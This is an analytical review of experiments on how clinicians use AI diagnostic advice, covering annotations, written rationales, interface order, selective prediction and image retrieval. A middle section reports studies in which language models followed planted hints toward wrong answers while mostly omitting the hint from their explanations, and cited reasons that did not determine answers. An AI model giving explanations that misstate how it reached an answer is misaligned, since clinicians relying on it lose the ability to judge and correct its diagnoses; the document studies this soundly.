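### Arrows beside correct diagnoses

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested arrows instead of heat maps. A radiologist drew the arrows to point at the area each diagnosis was based on, and written findings described what was supposed to be there. The 223 participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Everyone reviewed eight patients, half with arrows and half without. The analysis excluded two of the patients, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark.

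The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042). Accuracy among the radiologists rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The radiologists were already right most of the time, but the arrows seemed to help them on the hardest case.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accuracy measured how often participants agreed with it. A participant who accepted every diagnosis without opening the X-ray would have scored 100%. When the advice was attributed to an AI and came with arrows, the non-radiologists scored 86.8%, so they rejected about one correct diagnosis in eight.

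The arrows led people to keep more correct advice, so their correct-advice loss in the break-even formula is negative. The experiment can't show how the arrows affect the catch rate. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, as people did in an earlier experiment with the same materials, and a persuasive arrow might make that more likely.

It would have to make it a lot worse to cancel the benefit. Suppose the arrows lowered the non-radiologists' catch rate by 20 points (an invented figure). They would still raise overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than

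5.7 / (5.7 + 20) ≈ 22%

of cases. The 5.7 points came from a radiologist's flawless arrows, though, and a real AI would sometimes put an arrow in the wrong place next to a correct diagnosis.

### Rejecting correct advice on brain scans

Later research that gave doctors both right and wrong advice supports the idea that marks help them accept correct advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial in The Lancet Digital Health in which 50 radiologists and 75 less expert readers looked for bleeding on 50 head CTs. They read every scan once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The trial appears to be the published version of a study described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which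 had the same number of readers and scans and the same three conditions.

Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. A hypothetical reader who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with this advice. Much of this gain could come from receiving the right answer, whether or not the scan was marked. The better evidence for the marks is that annotated advice reduced *underreliance*, the rejection of correct advice, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

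Rejecting correct advice lowered the readers' performance more than accepting wrong advice did, but they could still have missed many of the AI's errors. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, so in each round with AI, each reader had about 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejected 15% of the correct predictions and accepted half of the wrong ones (again, invented figures) would make six errors by rejecting correct advice and five by accepting wrong advice. With four times as many correct predictions as wrong ones, underreliance causes more errors whenever the rejection rate for correct advice is over a quarter of the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

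As AI improves, the imbalance between errors from rejecting its correct outputs and errors from accepting its wrong ones grows. In the lung trial, where the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, the pathologists also made far more errors by rejecting correct labels than by accepting wrong ones.

The pattern extends beyond head CTs. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, from knee MRI to heart tracings, in which ignoring the AI's advice was more common and more consequential than following it too readily. But the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

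These results only partly support the common criticism that explanations mainly cause overtrust. Rosenbacke (2025) found in a review that clinicians trusted AI more when it came with explanations and could come to rely on it too much. Kayser and colleagues' results for text fit that criticism, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians did slightly better with heat maps even when the model was biased. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, likewise found both positive and negative effects among 53 studies of systems that explained their output or showed how uncertain it was.

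An annotation that makes readers agree more often with all of an AI's advice, right or wrong, will reduce underreliance but increase overtrust. If the AI is accurate, readers' average accuracy will still rise. The drop in underreliance on the AI for head CTs is therefore good for accuracy, but it isn't evidence that readers became better at telling right advice from wrong.

Whether a mark can help with that probably depends on how well the reader can judge the marked tissue. A radiologist will usually dismiss a mark on a harmless calcium deposit, like the one in the hemorrhage study, but an inexperienced doctor may mistake it for fresh blood because both look bright on a head CT.

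## Written explanations and step-by-step reasoning from language models

A written rationale can name a finding that a heat map only highlights, and it can explain how that finding leads to the diagnosis. To check the rationale, a clinician has to judge what it says the scan shows, its general medical facts about the disease, and the inference from both to the diagnosis. Anyone with medical training can check the facts and follow the inference from the text alone, but checking the image findings requires the scan and the skill to read it.

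### A false finding in a valid argument

In an invented example, a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath. An AI reads her chest CT, taken after an injection of dye that makes blood vessels look bright. It concludes that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. In fact, she has no clot. She breathed during the scan, which blurred one of the arteries.

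| The AI's rationale | Correct? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An artery in the right lung has a dark gap in the dye. | No, the dark area is blur from movement | Open the scan and recognize the blur |
| A clot keeps dye out of part of an artery, which leaves a dark gap. | Yes | Medical knowledge |
| A clot in the lung often causes sudden shortness of breath. | Yes | Medical knowledge |
| The patient therefore probably has a clot in the lung. | No, although it follows from the other lines | Reasoning, which finds no fault |

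An emergency physician who reads only the text will find two true facts and a sound inference, and may trust the diagnosis more after checking it. A second language model that reviewed the text without the scan would find nothing wrong either. A chest radiologist who opened the scan would probably notice that the neighboring vessels were blurred at the same level. The emergency physician's best chance of catching the error is evidence from outside the rationale, such as a normal result on a blood test that usually detects clots. Otherwise, the patient may get a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding, for a clot she doesn't have.

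Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, found that language models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. They argue that this is probably because the models misread subtle details in the image and later steps build on the mistake.

A finding is easier to check if the rationale shows where it is. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,000 medical images for training models to do this, with boxes that link each reasoning step to a region of the image. A box would show the radiologist where the blurred artery is, but it would help the emergency physician much less because she would still have to tell blur from a clot.

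### Does the text record how the model reached its answer?

A language model generates text piece by piece, and the text it has already written can influence what comes next. Written reasoning can therefore shape the answer, much as an intermediate output does, only if the model writes it before the answer. Even then, the reasoning may leave out whatever determined the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added a hint stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

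In a hospital, the hint could be a wrong suspected diagnosis in a referral letter. A model might adopt it and write a rationale that cites only the patient's symptoms. A doctor who read the rationale would think the AI had reached the same diagnosis independently, and count one person's guess as two opinions.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the evidence the models cited affected their answers. Each reasoning step quoted a passage from the question, and the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the stated reasoning often didn't determine the answer.

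That test probably makes the models look less faithful than they are. One sample question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, a combination that points to a rare inherited disease. A good doctor would give the same answer without the silver hair, even though the hair was one of her reasons. Afolabi and colleagues add that removing passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so even a high correction rate means at most 8 corrected answers. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when passages were missing.

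*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a similar test with the same weakness. In that test, only 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited influenced the answer. In one case, the model cited heart defects, an underactive parathyroid gland, the child's malformations and the mother's substance use, but only the first two affected its answer. A doctor could not have told from the wording which reasons mattered.

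Changing a stated finding has a much larger effect on a model's answer than removing one. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) had two medical models answer yes-or-no questions about radiology images. They edited one detail in each model's reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present, and made the model continue from the altered text. The answer changed to fit the edit in 73.5% of eligible questions for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, so the reasoning usually influenced the answer in at least these two models.

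The result is also relevant to whether a clinician can get a better answer by correcting a rationale, as the dermatologists tried to do by correcting detected features. A doctor who types a correction into a chat adds outside information rather than rewriting the model's own words. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it 33.3% of the time and MedGemma's 55.9%. Both models were least likely to respond to edits that changed left to right or right to left.

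A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. If a doctor confirms the findings on the scan and the inference is sound, the diagnosis has good support. But a rationale that only sounds convincing is weak evidence, because a model can write one for a wrong diagnosis too. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right in 80% of cases, and its rationale convinces a doctor in 90% of the cases it gets right and 70% of the cases it gets wrong. Of 1,000 rationales, 720 for right diagnoses and 140 for wrong ones would convince her. A convincing rationale would therefore raise the chance that the AI is right from 80% to only 84%.

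Experts can't tell by grading a model's written reasoning whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and recommends experiments that change the input or the reasoning and observe the effect on the answer.

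### Explanations of skin diagnoses for lay people

The rationales that Xu and colleagues tested could not have been faithful. An image classifier diagnosed each skin condition, and the language model GPT-4V then explained that diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues recruited 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant saw a classifier's diagnosis with only a confidence score, a heat map, similar images that had the same diagnosis, or text from GPT-4V. The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the classifier was right on ten of them.

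Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each form of advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Across the four forms of explanation, the more a form helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. We would expect this if the forms differed in how persuasive they were rather than in how well they exposed errors.

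Persuasion still raised average accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the confidence score alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. It would raise lay people's accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than

4.8 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 42%

of cases. An average hides which mistakes people made, though. Most of the improvement from AI came from recognizing harmless moles, so it spared people false alarms more than it helped them find cancers.

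Lay people also followed the written explanations when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, low-rated text raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the published study.

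In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a standard warning sign. Looking at the photograph would not have exposed this error, unlike the one in the blurred artery example, because an unusual mole can really be lopsided. A reader would have to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and how much weight to give the sign.

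### Primary care physicians and the same kinds of explanation

The physicians had a harder task. They saw a photograph without the patient's history and entered up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right in about 79% of their cases, raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points.

The preprint and the published article give different impressions of whether explanations helped. The preprint's abstract says that experienced physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. According to Zewe, the published article (Nature Medicine, August 2026) found that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from the written explanations. The published version is the one to follow, and the preprint's figures are consistent with it. In the preprint, physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the confidence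 score alone and by 17.7 with the written explanations, although the difference was not statistically significant.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any form of advice. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and the result doesn't establish that their expertise acted as a firewall, as Columbia DBMI describes it. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would follow bad advice without becoming less accurate. Xu and colleagues could have measured this directly by counting how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis.

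The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. They found more deferential participants among 320 medical students than among the physicians, and take this as evidence that experience protects against deference. But participants could also meet this definition because the cases were hard. Each physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice. With an 11.5% chance of being right on each, 69% to 78% of them would get none right even if they ignored the AI completely. Students, who know less dermatology, would get none right more often even without deferring.

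The confusion also affects the study's finding that deferential people did worse than others before they saw the AI. Some of that difference comes from how the study defines deference, since weaker participants are less likely to get a case right when the AI doesn't help them.

The written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was almost zero (0.08) without AI and 0.49 with the explanations. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can order a biopsy or refer the patient, so this could be worth some loss of accuracy. Among lay people, the explanations made confidence a worse guide when the AI was wrong.

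### Seeing the advice before or after making a diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the output and answered again. The other half diagnosed each photograph with the output on screen, then answered again after it disappeared.

By the second answer, the two halves were about equally accurate among lay people and physicians. But more people were deferential when the AI came first. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. According to Columbia DBMI, the published study also reports that physicians deferred more when the AI came first.

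The effect on physicians is plausible, since someone who has already made a diagnosis can use it to judge the explanation, but the evidence is thin. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, which left about 19 in each group, so a difference of 19 percentage points is about four physicians. Experiments on the design of clinical software provide better evidence on when to show advice.

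### One diagnosis, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's advice. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

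| | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' accuracy | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 60–68% | – | – |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 65–73% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 63–70% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 73–80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The third column is an estimate. The paper gives the gains, the share of right diagnoses that radiologists accepted, and the fact that GPT-4 outperformed every group, which together set these limits.)

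Radiologists did best overall with step-by-step reasoning, and significantly better than with a single diagnosis (p = 0.040). But they followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis (last column), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses but replaced at most 37% of them with the right one. GPT-4 was right in 80 of every 100 cases, and the radiologists accepted at least 90.8% of those diagnoses, which gave them at least 72.6 correct cases. Their overall accuracy was below 80%, so at most 7.4 more correct cases could have come from correcting GPT-4's 20 errors.

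Radiologists accepted more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, particularly when the explanation was faulty. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was faulty, they agreed with 94.0% of diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of single diagnoses. They agreed slightly less often (90.8%) when the step-by-step reasoning was correct, whereas close checking should have made them more suspicious of faulty reasoning.

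GPT-4's own accuracy also explains part of the result. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. If radiologists are right 90% of the time when GPT-4 is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong (invented figures close to the published ones), one more correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 20 would raise their accuracy by 3 percentage points, out of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.016).

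They also compared the formats only on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three. The published percentages fit eight such cases:

| No AI | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.6% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

In this comparison, the reasoning had no significant advantage, and the ranked list did at least as well. GPT-4's accuracy was high enough that it was almost certainly right in all eight cases, which would leave clinicians no errors to catch in the fairest comparison of the formats.

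The ranked list seems to have done badly mainly because radiologists followed its first choice when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where this choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from considering others, but that can't explain why radiologists passed over a right answer that was on the list. The cases may matter more than the format. GPT-4 was wrong on a different number of cases in each group, and the additional cases it got wrong in the list group may have had an especially tempting wrong answer. An experiment could rule this out by presenting the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

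### Better rationales for right and wrong diagnoses

A team at Seoul National University Hospital tested whether well-written rationales make errors harder to catch. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases. According to the blog of RT Medical, a Brazilian company, the readers worked alone in one session and with a language model in the next, and chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

The readers saw advice from one of two models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The descriptions probably account for much of the gap, but GPT-5 is also the stronger model, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

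AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* summarizes the main results of a study published in Radiology in August 2026. Higher-quality rationales lowered the odds that a reader rejected a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds that a reader accepted a wrong one by 71%. Greater reader expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%.

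To see what these odds mean, take a reader who rejects 20% of right suggestions and accepts 40% of wrong ones (invented figures). With a better rationale, she would reject about 16.5% of the right ones and accept about 53.3% of the wrong ones. If she always found the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, the better rationale would raise her accuracy only if the AI was wrong in fewer than

3.5 / (3.5 + 13.3) ≈ 21%

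of cases. GPT-5 was wrong in 24% and GPT-4o in 73%, so better rationales would have lowered this reader's accuracy with either model. In practice, she would replace some wrong suggestions with other wrong diagnoses, which would make the loss smaller and the limit higher.

A reader with more expertise would accept about 26% of the wrong suggestions instead of 40%. If the two effects multiply, a better-written rationale would raise that to about 38%, cancelling most of the protection from expertise.

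In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumor, which is usually benign, in her chest wall. The AI suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive cancer. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Either tumor can look like that, so a reader could have confirmed every finding and still been misled. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, a man with diabetes had a dangerous fungal infection of the lungs. Three of five readers misdiagnosed him on their own, but all five were correct after reading an excellent rationale.

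Giving a model written descriptions instead of images also changes who can catch a false finding. If a doctor describes a blurred artery as a clot, the model's rationale will repeat her mistake in confident prose, and she is the person least likely to notice it. A brain MRI study points to the same problem. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that the language model was more accurate when more experienced readers supplied the input. Less experienced readers gained the most from its help, even though their descriptions were worse.

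### What newer models may change

The trials with doctors used GPT-4V, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, all of which OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models should misread fewer scans and so produce fewer rationales that start from a false finding. Persuasive text is also more useful on average when the AI is wrong less often. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the better rationale would raise the invented reader's accuracy by 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 13.3 ≈ 2.7 points.

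She would still catch fewer of the remaining errors, which would probably be on cases that doctors also misread, as in the lung pathology trial. A newer model may also write a better argument for a wrong diagnosis than GPT-4o could. Researchers could measure this by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis with a rationale from either an older or a newer model, and counting how many in each group reject it.

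## Interfaces designed to make clinicians check

With heat maps, example images and written rationales, clinicians decide how much to check. Software can also push them to check. It can prompt them for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's, hide predictions that are probably wrong, put comparison images beside a diagnosis, or block the next case until they have completed a check.

### The clinician's diagnosis first

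Asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's is mainly meant to improve recognition, the third of the four steps in catching an error. A doctor who has already settled on heart failure will notice that the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia conflicts with hers. Diagnosing first should also help with the second step, looking, because she has to examine the patient's data before she sees the AI's advice.

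Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using references such as PubMed, then gave their answers to the AI, read its analysis and could revise them. In both groups, the system could show where the physician and the AI disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale that covered the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

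| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The scores without AI are the second-opinion group's first answers.)

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher than those who diagnosed first, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favor of diagnosing first to 7.6 points in favor of seeing the AI first, so diagnosing first is unlikely to have had a large advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

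These scores can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the researchers planted no errors and did not separate good AI advice from bad. Neither group outscored the AI alone, so any gains from correcting the AI's errors did not outweigh the losses from leaving its good advice unused. In the second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's analysis.

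### Why early advice helped here and did harm elsewhere

Early advice did harm in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, where many of the suggestions were wrong. If seeing advice early makes people follow it more, early advice will help when it is usually good, as it was in Everett and colleagues' trial. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI first deferred to it more, but this finding concerned only cases where the AI was wrong.

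Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) measured both sides of this trade-off with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the predictions. The table shows both groups' final accuracy on the findings that radiologists are most likely to agree on.

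| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and cost 2 points when it was right. The break-even formula works for a change of procedure as well as for an extra output, and here it gives

2 / (2 + 4) ≈ 33%.

The AI was wrong on roughly 6% of all findings. At that rate, answering first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance, but a small overall loss would fit Everett and colleagues' result.

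The type of task may matter too. A mammogram rating has a few possible values, but a written case can have dozens of diagnoses, and an AI's list may include one that the physician hadn't considered. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect if doctors saw them afterward. An early list could therefore help physicians think of the right disease, but it could also make them less critical of the AI.

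The second opinion in Everett and colleagues' trial was also less independent than it seemed. The AI received the physician's answers along with the case, and they seem to have influenced it even though it was told to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI could therefore have falsely confirmed a physician's wrong diagnosis. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyze the case before it receives the physician's answer and hiding the analysis until the physician has finished.

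Diagnosing first took an average of 688 seconds per case in this trial, compared with 631 with the AI first, but the difference was not significant. When the six participants who had not followed the instructions were excluded, the average for diagnosing first rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first (p = 0.016). The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups.

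### Keeping or abandoning a first answer

The fourth step is choosing well when the AI disagrees with a diagnosis the clinician has made independently. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and they revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. With so few changes, they would have done almost as well without the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90% across all findings), so they probably should have changed many more answers.

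In another experiment, participants gave up right answers too easily. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first.

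Classifying first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who had classified first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. These figures are also catch rates, because there were only two possible answers. The researchers had predicted a difference in the opposite direction, but this one may be due to chance. A simple comparison of the two groups in that block, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

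In the group that classified first, unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, but final accuracy fell below it as the AI got worse. These participants must have replaced some of their right answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in testing, so participants who kept disagreeing with it may have doubted themselves instead. Only 6 of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

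The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience in their specialty, while the participants in the heart-sound experiment rated their own listening skills at 3 out of 5 on average. A first diagnosis can protect a clinician from wrong advice only if she is confident enough to keep it. Outside medicine, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers who judged before seeing the AI's advice were less easily misled. But half of the AI's recommendations in that experiment were misleading, so resisting them was much more useful than it would be with an accurate diagnostic AI.

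### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

With *selective prediction*, software withholds predictions that it identifies as likely to be wrong and tells the clinician it has done so. If this works, the clinician doesn't have to notice or recognize the error, but she still has to reach the right diagnosis on her own.

The University of Michigan team that had tested heat maps with biased models also tested this approach, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 259 hospital clinicians, who each judged nine patients with acute respiratory failure. As in the earlier experiment, a patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or any combination of them. The clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition.

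The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI and the other six with it. Three of those six had at least one AI prediction that was probably wrong. About half of the clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the suspect predictions. The table shows treatment decisions for the diseases with suspect predictions. A false positive is an unnecessary treatment, and a false negative is a missed treatment.

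| | Clinicians alone | Wrong AI prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. False negatives rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Accuracy with abstention was not significantly different from accuracy without AI, so accuracy alone does not show the shift toward missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

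Hiding the AI's score probably affects the two kinds of error differently, because a missing score can't encourage treatment but can still discourage it. A wrongly high score for pneumonia leads some clinicians to prescribe antibiotics, and hiding it removes that prompt. A wrongly low score leads some clinicians to dismiss the disease. Hiding it should make them consider pneumonia again, but they may take the missing score as a sign that the AI found nothing.

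The predictions that remain on the screen could add to the problem. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI shows a high score for heart failure but abstains on pneumonia. The clinician has one good explanation for the patient's breathing trouble, so she may treat the heart failure and give less thought to pneumonia.

A written reminder is unlikely to be enough, because clinicians had to confirm before they started that an abstention does not indicate whether the patient has the disease. Experience with decision-support software might help. The false-negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

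Some of the rise in missed treatments could also come from the order of the cases. The clinicians all judged patients without AI first and may have become less thorough later in the survey. The false-negative rate was almost the same whether the AI was wrong or abstained, as expected if tiredness affected both groups. But tiredness doesn't easily explain why only the group that saw wrong predictions gave more unnecessary treatments.

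The experiment also made abstention look better than it would in a hospital. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and about nine in ten of those were wrong. Real software has to guess. Suppose that an AI makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of which are wrong, and withholds the 200 it is least sure of, including 60 of the wrong ones. If accuracy on those 60 rises from 50% to 55%, as in the experiment, clinicians get 3 more right. But the software has also withheld 140 correct predictions. If accuracy on those falls from 85% to 75%, clinicians get 14 fewer right. (All of these figures except the 50% and 55% are invented.)

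Abstention added little time. The median clinician took 20 minutes to finish the whole survey with it and 19 minutes without it.

Another option is to show the AI's information without recommending what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. This design aims at the fourth step by leaving the final decision more clearly to the clinician, but people who can more easily disregard a biased flag may also disregard a useful one.

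### Comparison images for the suggested diagnosis

*2-factor retrieval* is meant to help clinicians recognize a wrong diagnosis by showing what the suggested disease usually looks like. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, designed it for chest X-rays. It works as follows:

1. The AI suggests a diagnosis, such as pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse).
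2. The software retrieves four X-rays of other patients in whom physicians have confirmed a pneumothorax.
3. The physician compares the four images with the patient's X-ray.
4. She accepts the diagnosis if the patient's X-ray shows the same signs, and otherwise looks for another.

The "two factors" are the software's retrieval of correct examples and the physician's judgment that they match the patient. The retrieved images play no part in the AI's prediction, unlike the prototypes in the fetal ultrasound study. They can't show why the AI chose the diagnosis, so the physician checks only the diagnosis.

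Solomon and colleagues tested the method with 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three in each of four formats, and chose from 14 possible answers. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
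| Diagnosis and retrieved images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians were 5 points more accurate with the retrieved images than with the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, the images made no difference. Each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the 5-point gain could be due to chance. If it is real, the images helped physicians accept correct diagnoses but didn't help them catch errors. The paper reports 70% as the method's overall accuracy, but that figure matches the accuracy in cases where the AI was right. Across all cases, accuracy would be about 55% with the images and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Physicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis every time would have scored 67%.

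The method looks better when the results are split by confidence. When physicians had little confidence in their answer, they were right about 30% of the time with the retrieved images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. But they rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the images may have changed which answers they felt unsure about. If the images made some physicians doubt correct answers, accuracy among low-confidence answers would rise without anyone making a better diagnosis. The percentages also combine cases the AI got right and wrong, so they are not evidence that unsure physicians caught more errors.

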